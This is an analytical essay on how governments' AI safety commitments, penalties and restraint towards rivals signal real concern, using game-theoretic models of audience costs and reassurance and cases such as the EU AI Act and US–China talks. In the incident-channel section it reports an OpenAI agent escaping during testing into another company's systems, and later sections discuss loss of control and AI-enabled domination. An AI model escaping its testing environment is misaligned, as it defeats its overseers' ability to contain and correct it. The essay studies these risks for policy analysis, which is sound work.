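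Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put assets in escrow to make a promise of restraint more credible. They point out that this wouldn't require American voters to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, or other countries to retain leverage over the United States. They admit it would be an unfamiliar step for a government. Both sides would have to trust whoever held the assets, and somebody would still have to detect a breach.

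In Quek's examples, preparations serve as the deposit. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantánamo Bay. This was disruptive, but it would reduce American losses if war came, so it made the threat of war more believable. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, received that report just before he proposed a settlement. An AI equivalent might be to train hundreds of independent auditors before making audits compulsory. The government would recover the value of the training by introducing the requirement.

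### Who would punish a broken promise?

The theory of tied hands depends heavily on audience costs. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models these costs as growing while a public confrontation continues. In this model, once a crisis begins, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and military strength has no direct effect. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

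The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted by Quek, examined a dozen great-power crises and reported in 2012 that he had found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, vague wording and escape clauses in AI agreements are only weak evidence of unconcern, because concerned governments want a way out too.

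Audience costs may be even weaker for promises about AI than for threats of war. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. They do cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) in which audience costs helped make assurances credible. In a real case, though, voters would first have to notice the breach, and few keep track of the rules for testing AI models.

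Authoritarian leaders also have domestic audiences. As Slantchev notes, an autocrat depends on a small group, such as generals and the heads of the secret police, and may lose his life as well as his office if they turn against him. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that these elites can impose audience costs when they can coordinate against the leader. On her account, many one-party states can generate audience costs about as well as democracies, but personal dictatorships can't.

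In 2013, Jessica Chen Weiss described a different mechanism in China. The Chinese government can tie its hands by allowing nationalist protests, because crowds are risky to disperse and may turn on a government that gives in to foreigners. It allowed protests in 1999 after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, when it wanted to calm a dispute over a collision with an American spy plane.

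Neither mechanism makes a Chinese promise about AI safety much more credible. People are unlikely to protest if Beijing relaxes a testing requirement. Senior officials might care more, but Xi Jinping has concentrated so much power that it's hard to imagine them removing him over it. But China may be at less of a disadvantage to the United States than the theory suggests, because American voters are also unlikely to enforce such a promise.

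A foreign government must also be able to see the penalty and believe in it. Slantchev warns that an autocrat used to a different political system may not believe that a democratic leader is constrained.

Three commitments about AI show how much these conditions vary.

| Commitment | Who could punish a breach | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | The other government, if it found out | A secret order |
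| President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | Mainly voters | A later president's signature |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The European Commission, if a company is in breach | A new law, agreed by the European Parliament and member states |

### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They arranged no inspections and set no penalty for a breach. Launch procedures for nuclear weapons are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, so neither side could expect to detect a breach by the other. If the chance of detection were 2%, a penalty of 25 units would deter a state only from breaches that gained it 0.5 units or less.

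The promise may still hold, because most leaders would gain nothing from letting a machine decide when to launch their most destructive weapons. The main argument for letting it decide comes from the theory of tied hands. According to Reiter, supporters of that theory explained the Soviet "Dead Hand" system as a way to make retaliation certain by removing human judgment from the decision. Reiter himself thinks leaders want to keep their choices open, which suggests that few of them would want such a system.

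A promise that a government would keep anyway is weak evidence of concern. The United States had already committed to keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so Biden gave up nothing by repeating it. If 90% of concerned governments and 80% of unconcerned ones would have made the statement, making it raises the probability that a government is concerned only from 40% to 43%. A government could also be sincere about nuclear weapons without worrying about losing control of AI in a laboratory or on the internet.

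Biden left office two months later, and the statement did not legally bind his successor. If Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks is accurate, President Trump has since accepted a broader version of the same principle. The most likely reason the principle has survived is that it requires so little of either government.

### The repeal of Biden's executive order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to share their safety test results with the government. But it could not bind the next president, who revoked it on his first day in office.

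Audience costs encouraged the repeal of Biden's order. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so Trump would have broken his word by keeping the order. Audience costs can hold a leader to his own promises, but not to those of a predecessor he campaigned against. In 2023, a foreign observer should therefore have treated the order as evidence about Biden and his officials, not about how the United States would behave after the next election.

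The repeal is not very strong evidence about Trump's own concern. He revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, on subjects from immigration to climate change, and a president worried about AI might have wanted to replace his rival's order with his own. But the replacement Trump signed three days later aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and did not restore the reporting requirement.

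Suppose that 70% of concerned presidents and 90% of unconcerned ones would have revoked the order in his position. His revoking it then lowers the probability that he was concerned from 0.4 to about 0.34. If half of the concerned presidents who revoked it would also have left the reporting requirement out of the replacement, compared with 85% of the unconcerned ones, the probability falls to about 0.23. Leaving out the requirement is therefore stronger evidence than the revocation. Both are evidence about his views in January 2025, and he may have changed his mind since.

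### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has much stronger penalties. The European Commission can fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If testing a model properly would delay its release and cost the company €400 million, a 30% chance of the maximum fine would not be enough to make it test, because the expected fine would be only €180 million. At a 70% chance, the expected fine would be €420 million, and the company would do better to run the tests even if its managers thought AI catastrophe was nonsense.

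These fines penalize companies, not the EU. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, and others can sue it for failing to act, but the Commission is unlikely to suffer much for being lenient towards an AI developer. The Act therefore binds companies more tightly than it binds the Commission. Evidence of European concern has to come from the decision to pass the law and from how the Commission enforces it.

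Passing the AI Act was easier for the EU than it would have been for the United States, because most of the leading developers it affects are American. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had AI companies of their own to protect, argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. They eventually accepted the rules, which is better evidence of concern than support from a member state with no such companies, although they may simply have been unwilling to block the whole law.

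The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved the deadlines from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed it only eight months earlier. A European law is harder to undo than an executive order, but companies that lobby against a deadline still have a realistic chance of delaying it.

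The delay is weak evidence that the EU has stopped worrying about catastrophic AI risk. The postponed duties mostly cover uses such as hiring, exams and credit scoring, where the main dangers are discrimination and unsafe products. The Act deals with catastrophic risk chiefly through separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the Act's preamble, these risks can include help with making weapons and problems in controlling a model. The EU left those duties in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began on schedule in August 2026. Postponing those duties would have been much stronger evidence against concern.

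The Commission can still choose not to use that power. A large fine on an American company would be ambiguous, since an unconcerned Commission might impose one to help European competitors. A fine on Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, for neglecting systemic risks would be better evidence of concern, because it would hurt a company that European governments want to succeed.

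## Does restraint towards rivals show concern about AI?

A government that fears AI might show restraint towards its rivals as well as regulate its own companies. It might offer to slow AI development, share safety research or admit foreign inspectors, and observers often take such restraint as a sign of fear. But rivals can exploit restraint, so the decision also depends on how much the government trusts them. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in connection with weapons.

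### The security dilemma

In what political scientists call the security dilemma, states that only want to be safe arm against each other because they cannot see each other's motives. If one buys missiles to defend itself, its neighbour does the same, and both have spent money without becoming safer. The dilemma can also arise with AI, because a government that speeds up development only because it fears being dominated looks from abroad much like one that wants to dominate.

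Scholars disagree about how often a state can convince others that its intentions are benign. Offensive realists, a school of international relations theory, hold that states can never be confident about each other's intentions and so have to assume the worst. Their critics reply that a state can show benign intentions by doing something a hostile state would be unwilling to do, such as cutting the forces it would need for an invasion. As Yoder and Haynes explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), offensive realists see a "Goldilocks problem" with such gestures. Any gesture risky enough to put off a hostile state is also too risky for a benign one, so a hostile state will make the same gestures as a benign state.

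### Kydd's two-round game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) and developed the model in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In the model, two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Yoder and Haynes give these payoffs.

| What happens | A benign state gets | A hostile state gets |
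|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Being exploited is equally bad for benign and hostile states, but only a hostile state would rather exploit a cooperative partner than cooperate with it. Two benign states are in much the same position as the stag hunters described earlier.

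Each state knows its own type, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. If the states met only once, a benign state with trust of 0.2 would expect a payoff of −0.4 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, even if it were sure that every benign state would cooperate, so it would defect. Cooperation in a single meeting requires trust of at least 0.5, and below that level two benign states end up in a conflict neither wants.

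Kydd's solution is to add a first round in which less is at stake. The first-round payoffs are those in the table multiplied by *s*, the stakes of the first round relative to the second. Each state sees what the other did in the first round before choosing again. Benign states cooperate in the second round only if both sides cooperated in the first, and hostile states always defect in the second. If trust is 0.2 and the receiver believes that only benign states cooperate in the first round, the expected total payoffs are as follows.

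| First-round stakes | Benign: cooperate / defect | Hostile: cooperate / defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.12 | Hostile states want to imitate |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only benign states cooperate |
| 0.8 | 0.08 / 0.16 | −0.08 / 0.32 | Neither type cooperates |

At stakes of 0.3, a hostile state gives up little by behaving well and can then exploit its partner when the stakes are higher. In equilibrium, only some hostile states do this, as in the partial pooling described earlier. At stakes of 0.8, a benign state has an 80% chance of meeting a hostile one and losing 0.8, which is too much to risk for the prospect of later cooperation.

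The limits come from comparing each state's expected payoffs. If trust is *t*, a benign state expects *t*(2*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s* from cooperating at first and *ts* from defecting. When *t* is below one half, it will cooperate if *s* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). A hostile state expects *t*(*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s* from cooperating and 2*ts* from defecting, so it will defect if *s* is at least 2*t*.

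| Trust | Smallest stakes that deter imitation | Largest stakes a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |

These limits match the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In two of these combinations, the stakes fall exactly on a limit, so one type is indifferent and either choice would fit.

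The upper limit is always above the lower one, so Kydd concluded that benign states can find a suitable first step however little they trust each other. This is a strong result against offensive realism, but it is hard to apply in practice. With trust of 0.05, the largest workable step is only about 11% bigger than the smallest. Governments can rarely measure the importance of a concession that precisely, and their rivals would have to value it the same way. Mutual defection in both rounds is also always an equilibrium, because neither state gains by being the only one to cooperate. Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic for states that could do better, which is more plausible for wary partners than for bitter enemies.

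### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions, each with 24 to 43 repetitions of the game. The software paired players at random and showed each one their own type, benign or hostile. Players knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The best outcome in the second round paid $1 and the worst paid nothing, while the first-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned $0.50 if they were right.

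As Kydd predicted, a cooperative first move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Since about half of all players should have been benign, the likelihood ratio of a cooperative move rose from less than 1.5 to more than 5. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

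But benign pairs cooperated far less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations, it predicts that they would always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, and even with trust of two thirds it peaked at 54%. With trust of one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at intermediate stakes, including stakes at which the model predicts they would always cooperate. The results gave little support to Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance.

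Part of the gap arose because players were too pessimistic. In situations where a benign player would have done better to cooperate first, players defected 43% of the time. For example, with trust of two thirds and stakes of 0.6, cooperating had an expected payoff of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Those who defected were also worse at judging their partners, guessing correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

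The participants were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced officials might behave more as the model predicts. But unlike governments, the students knew the exact payoffs and the exact chance that their partner was benign, and they could see every move. If benign players so often failed to cooperate under those conditions, a government's refusal to cooperate on AI is fairly weak evidence that it is hostile.

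### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, when the Reagan administration believed that Moscow routinely cheated on arms agreements. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes how his concessions grew. In 1986 he accepted on-site inspections at the Stockholm talks on military security in Europe, over the objections of the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. The chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason.

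In 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles be tied to limits on American missile defence. He then accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe and to remove a class of shorter-range missiles too. These concessions led to the INF Treaty that December, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later, he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

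The troop cuts illustrate Kydd's requirement that a reassuring gesture be harder for an aggressive state to make than for a defensive one. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted those tank divisions in place, while one who only wanted to defend the Soviet Union could more easily do without them.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev made his boldest concessions after he came to trust Reagan at their summits in Geneva and Reykjavik. That fits Kydd's arithmetic, in which a rise in trust from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the largest acceptable first step from 0.25 to 0.67. The Americans gave Gorbachev little in return, but they didn't exploit his concessions or gloat about them, and he kept making them.

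Sceptics say that Gorbachev had no choice, because the Soviet economy could no longer support the arms race. If they are right, his concessions showed weakness rather than good intentions. As an invented example, suppose Washington initially put the probability that Gorbachev was benign at 0.2, and thought a benign leader would make such concessions 90% of the time. If economic pressure would have made a hostile leader concede 70% of the time, the concessions should have raised that probability only to 0.24. If a hostile leader would have conceded 20% of the time, it should have risen to 0.53.

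Wheeler and colleagues agree that economic decline made the concessions possible, but deny that it made them inevitable. They argue that Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, Gorbachev's closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, would probably have chosen confrontation despite inheriting the same economy. This is the right comparison, although it relies on a guess about how Grishin and Romanov would have governed. Other scholars object that the Soviet nuclear arsenal made the concessions safe. The accusations of treason suggest that senior officers disagreed, so I think the concessions should count as a real, if imperfect, signal.

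However, they signalled Gorbachev's intentions towards the West, and were much weaker evidence of how much he feared nuclear war. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev listed awareness of nuclear devastation among Gorbachev's motives, but also the belief that nobody would attack the Soviet Union. A leader who feared nuclear war as much, but was less confident that the West would not attack, might have built more missiles.

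### Concerned or not, trusting or not

The same problem arises when two rivals consider slowing their AI development. In this invented example, the reduction in danger from a joint slowdown is worth 6 to a concerned government and 1 to an unconcerned one. A joint slowdown also brings trade concessions worth 5 to either type of government. A government that slows down alone loses 4, and one that races while its rival slows down gains 3. If both race, each gets 0. Trust here means the probability that the rival will slow down too.

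| | Trust of 0.8 | Trust of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned** | Slows down (8.0, against 2.4 for racing) | Races (0.6, against −1.0 for slowing down) |
| **Unconcerned** | Slows down (4.0, against 2.4 for racing) | Races (0.6, against −2.0 for slowing down) |

Judging these four governments' concern by their conduct gives the wrong answer for two of them, the concerned but mistrustful one and the unconcerned but trusting one. In this example, concerned and unconcerned governments with the same level of trust behave differently only when that level is between about 0.33 and 0.57.

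Without the trade concessions, an unconcerned government would race at any level of trust, while a concerned one would slow down if its trust were above 0.57. A slowdown would then be strong evidence of concern, but racing could still reflect either a lack of concern or low trust.

Fear of AI can make a government less likely to show restraint, because it may also fear falling behind a reckless rival. If a concerned government lost 12 instead of 4 by slowing down alone, it would need trust of 0.6 before it joined a slowdown with trade concessions, slightly more than an unconcerned government needs.

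Washington and Beijing distrust each other. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written before the two presidents met in May 2026, reports that many Chinese analysts suspect American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. Some fear that joint testing of AI models would let the United States gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Others doubt that an American promise would survive Congress or the next election. The article also suggests that safety reviews would slow the release of American models and let Chinese ones catch up, so Washington has a reason to want Beijing to slow down too.

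A refusal by China to let Americans test its models would therefore be only modest evidence that it is unconcerned. If 60% of concerned Chinese governments and 75% of unconcerned ones would refuse, a refusal would lower the probability of concern from 0.4 to about 0.35. American chip controls are ambiguous for a similar reason. Relaxing them would reassure China, but it would also speed up the AI programme of a country that many American officials distrust, so an administration might keep them because it is concerned about AI.

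### Measures that depend less on the rival

A state that mistrusts its rival can still do something to reassure it by changing domestic policy. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, allowed many more Soviet Jews to emigrate and loosened censorship. He could begin these reforms without first trusting Reagan because the West could do little to exploit them. The reforms helped persuade American officials that Soviet aims were changing.

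A variation on Kydd's game shows why this can work. In this version, 60% of a state's payoff depends only on its own choice. For that part, a benign state gets 2 from reforming and 1 from not reforming, while a hostile state gets 1 from reforming and 2 from not reforming. The other 40% also depends on the rival's choice, as before. Even if a benign state is certain that its rival is hostile, it expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 from reforming and only 0.6 from not reforming. With these payoffs, a benign state will reform however little it trusts its rival, as long as more than half of its payoff depends only on its own choice. A hostile state facing the same rival would get 0.2 from reforming and 1.2 from not reforming, so it would need a large later reward to make imitating a benign state worthwhile.

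A government's domestic reforms can reassure foreigners only if those reforms relate to what it wants abroad. Even illiberal reforms can do this. After seizing power in South Korea in 1961, Park Chung-hee reassured the United States by suppressing communists, which indicated the side he would take in the Cold War. By contrast, a Chinese rule against politically awkward chatbots gives Washington little idea of how China would behave in a crisis over a runaway AI system.

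Some domestic measures are especially useful for judging a state's concern about AI, because mistrust of a rival is a poor excuse for neglecting them. The case for pausing development depends heavily on what the rival does, and the case for compulsory testing depends on it somewhat, since testing may delay a release while the rival presses ahead. But a government can protect employees who report dangers, or prepare a plan for shutting down an AI system that has escaped its operators, without giving its rival much advantage.

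A government might refuse to pause and also have no such emergency plan. Mistrust could easily explain the refusal, but it would hardly explain the missing plan. If 20% of concerned governments and 60% of unconcerned ones would lack a plan, then finding no plan lowers the probability that the government is concerned from 0.4 to about 0.18. A concerned government could still lack a plan through incompetence, and foreigners may not know whether a secret plan exists.

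A good plan would not make the government trustworthy, though, because a state that hopes to dominate its rivals with AI also has strong reason to keep that AI under control.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The only earlier one, held in Geneva in May 2024, suggests that attending such talks is weak evidence of concern about AI. America sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings, an American think tank. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Beijing seemed to treat those talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like past talks on climate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the channel lapsed when the American administration changed.

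In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A government with no fear of AI would still have had good reason to take part if it wanted a calmer trade relationship.

After that month's Washington summit, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with the safety channel mentioned earlier, which is for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should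 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Neither side gave up much. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The disputes over AI chips and export controls, where concessions would be a large sacrifice, were still unresolved when the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

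By Kydd's standard, the stakes in this arrangement are too low to reveal much about trustworthiness. If the later prize is a joint slowdown worth 100 and trust is 0.2, the first step must put at least 40 at stake to deter a hostile state from imitating a trustworthy one. If trust is 0.1, it must still put 20 at stake. A channel that puts only 1 at stake could separate the two types only if trust were almost exactly 0.005. It might reveal more about whether a state can be trusted with a modest next step. For a joint emergency exercise worth 4, stakes of 1 would be enough if trust were between 0.1 and 0.125.

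That assumes each side can see whether the other is cooperating, as the players could in Kydd's game. With an incident channel, a state could cheat by receiving the other side's warnings without reporting its own accidents, and the other side might never find out.

Joining the channel is also poor evidence of concern. If 95% of concerned governments and 90% of unconcerned ones would have joined, joining raises the probability that either government is concerned from 0.4 to only 0.41. The channel may still be worth having, because it can prevent a war even if both governments are indifferent to AI risk and distrust each other completely. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, and proposes emergency contact points as a first step towards building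 confidence. CBS News reported that analysts valued the summit's working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

Using the channel would be more informative than setting it up. Xiao describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government that privately warned its rival about an accident like that, before the rival could have learned of it, would be admitting a weakness and perhaps revealing what its country's models could do. If half of concerned governments and 15% of unconcerned ones would send such a warning, the warning would raise the probability that a government is concerned from 0.4 to about 0.69.

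The warning would also have to be about the sender's own systems, since even an unconcerned government would be happy to report a rival's accidents. Both governments might keep a warning secret, so they could learn a good deal about each other while outside observers still saw nothing.

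## Do these signals still work if AI could shift power sharply?

Fearon's and Kydd's games hold the balance of power between two states fixed. Advanced AI could change that balance after a state has sent its signal but before it has to keep its promise. A government that promises restraint while other states match its power may later have no equal, so its current conduct may be a poor guide to how it would act in that position.

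In the extreme case, AI would give one state a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its way by every means of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months might be enough, and that the winner's military edge would hold even against nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026) also argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could let one state disarm a nuclear rival.

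Others doubt that AI could shift power so sharply. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview, points out that if just 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived a first strike, it could still impose vast costs on the United States. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon himself thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Patell and Guest consider the question unsettled. But a rival that merely fears the leading state will gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it, and their model covers how the leading state could reassure that rival.

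### A leading state and a frightened rival

The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses how strong a signal of restraint to send. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack at once. If the rival waits, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate the rival.

These payoffs follow the structure of the model, with invented numbers, and leave out the cost of the signal.

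| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks at once | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Rival waits, leader dominates | 0 | 60 | −100 |
| Rival waits, leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival loses 10 by attacking and 100 if the leader dominates it, so it attacks whenever it puts the chance of domination above 10%. If it starts out believing there is a 30% chance that the leader is aggressive, it will attack unless the leader reassures it.

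A restrained leader would spend up to 10 on a sunk cost to avoid that attack. An aggressive leader would spend up to 70, because a successful signal lets it avoid a loss of 10 from war and then take a prize worth 60. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. If the signal required spending 8, both would send it, so the rival would still see a 30% chance of aggression and attack.

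Sunk costs can work for threats because a state that cares more about a dispute will spend more to show it. They fail here because the state that gains most from being believed is the one its rival has most reason to fear. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader also pays them whatever it does later, and the spending limits are again 10 and 70.

### What a penalty for domination can do

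A penalty that falls only on a leader that dominates, as described earlier, can keep the peace if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. With a penalty of 50, an aggressive leader still nets 10 from domination, so the rival attacks. If the penalty is 60, domination gains the leader nothing, so the rival waits even though it still thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is aggressive.

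The types separate only in the special case mentioned earlier, when an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. It might fear, for example, that the rival will soon build equally powerful AI. Suppose it would lose 15 by leaving the advantage unused, and the penalty is 75. An aggressive leader that accepts the penalty gets −15 whether it dominates or holds back. It does better by refusing and fighting now, which gives it −10. A restrained leader accepts and gets 0. In general, the loss from holding back must be at least the loss from war (10 here), and the penalty must be at least the gain from domination plus the loss from war (70 in total here).

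Separation tells the rival the leader's type, but it also leads to war whenever the leader is aggressive, which on these numbers is 30% of the time. If holding back reduced the aggressive leader's payoff by only 5, a penalty of 65 would keep the peace with both types, and the rival would learn nothing about which type it faced.

### Gains can outgrow penalties

A penalty that looks large when the leader accepts it may look small later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI-driven growth raised the value of domination from 60 to 600, a penalty of 60 would no longer deter the leader. The leader might also become too strong to punish. If the chance that anyone could still enforce the penalty fell to one in four, the penalty would have to be 240 to deter a gain of 60, and 2,400 to deter a gain of 600.

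Refundable deposits avoid some of the enforcement problem, but Patell and Guest see three difficulties with them. A leader could wait until it had its money back and then attack. A sum large enough to restrain a country with powerful AI might be politically impossible today. And an aggressive leader might seize the deposit.

Their most practical suggestion is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could destroy them if the United States committed an act of aggression. The host would never have to return this deposit. To attack another country and keep the chips, the United States would have to strike the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

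Safety agreements have the same weakness. A fixed fine for skipping safety tests may restrain a government while advanced AI is worth billions, but not once it is worth trillions. An observer who sees a government accept such a fine therefore learns little about how it will behave when the stakes are much higher.

### Intentions can change

The other general problem is that a state's type can change. A restrained leader may become aggressive after the rival has decided to trust it, perhaps because dominance looks more tempting as it comes within reach. In the model, the rival refrains from war only if the chance of such a change is no more than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If those losses are 10 and 100, the limit is 10%.

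This limit is hard to meet. If the advantage were five years away, the chance of the leader turning aggressive would have to stay below about 2.1% a year, and a single American presidential election could raise it above that. The limit is tighter still if the rival also sees a 5% chance that the leader is already aggressive, because the total chance of a later change over those five years then has to be below about 5.3%. The rival would accept more risk if war would do it more harm. If attacking a nuclear-armed leader meant a loss of 60, the rival would tolerate a 60% chance of domination.

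The formula assumes that a leader that turns aggressive would go on to dominate. But a binding penalty of 60 would still deter a new government that valued domination at 60 or less. The problem is most serious when the rival relies on the leader's good character, or when the new government values domination at more than the penalty.

Concern about AI can change too, though it won't necessarily weaken. As AI becomes more capable, officials may become both more tempted by it and more afraid of it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that since 2023 governments have come to see losing control of AI as more harmful. But part of their evidence is President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked, and this illustrates how quickly concern can fall as well as rise.

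### Removing the option altogether

A leader could avoid both problems by making domination impossible. Patell and Guest call such acts foreclosure guarantees. The leader might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, such as designing radically new weapons, or that refuse to use those abilities even when the government orders them to.

Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to confirm that the systems it knows about have these limits and that the leader has no other systems, which might require tracking most of the computing power in the country. Even a system with no dangerous abilities of its own could help scientists invent a weapon, or help engineers build a successor without these limits.

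Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors, the leader to unlock its weapons and the rival to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself when it enters the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to track its own location. Either device would reassure the rival only if it covered most of the leader's arsenal.

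A government worried about losing control of AI might reject some of these guarantees. To make a promise last through many generations of AI, engineers might have to build systems whose goals nobody can change. But many safety researchers want people to be able to correct an AI system's goals after they find a mistake. Refusing to lock in those goals is therefore weak evidence that a government is unconcerned.

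### From domination to danger

The hidden trait in this model is willingness to dominate, which is distinct from concern about AI but may be related to it. A government that fears losing control of powerful AI should value domination less, because it might not survive to enjoy it. Suppose that domination is worth 60 if the AI stays under control and that losing control is worth −500. Domination then has a negative expected value if the government puts the chance of losing control above about 11%.

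To adapt the model, suppose a concerned leader therefore has no wish to dominate, while an unconcerned one still values domination at 60. A safety programme is worth 30 to the concerned leader and 5 to the unconcerned one. The table shows the largest sacrifice each would accept to carry out a safety programme or to give up the means of domination. The latter requires verifiably not building the most powerful systems, and brings the same safety benefits as the programme.

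| Act | Concerned leader | Unconcerned leader | Costs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety programme, no threat of attack | 30 | 5 | 5 to 30 |
| Safety programme, rival will attack unless reassured | 40 | 75 | None |
| Giving up the means of domination, rival will attack unless reassured | 40 | 15 | 15 to 40 |
| Giving up the means of domination, no threat of attack | 30 | Refuses at any price | Anything up to 30 |

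When nobody is threatening war, as in the earlier examples, ordinary safety spending distinguishes a concerned leader from an unconcerned one. Under a threat of war it no longer does, because the unconcerned leader will also spend heavily to protect its chance of domination. The spending becomes informative again only if the concerned leader values the added safety at over 60 more than the unconcerned leader does, where 60 is the full value of the prize. If the added safety were worth 90 to the concerned leader instead of 30, that leader would pay up to 100, and only the concerned leader would fund a programme costing between 75 and 100.

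Giving up the means of domination distinguishes concerned leaders from unconcerned ones much more easily, because an unconcerned leader can't make that sacrifice and still dominate later. The signal is most informative when nobody is threatening the leader, because an unconcerned leader then has no reason to make the sacrifice.

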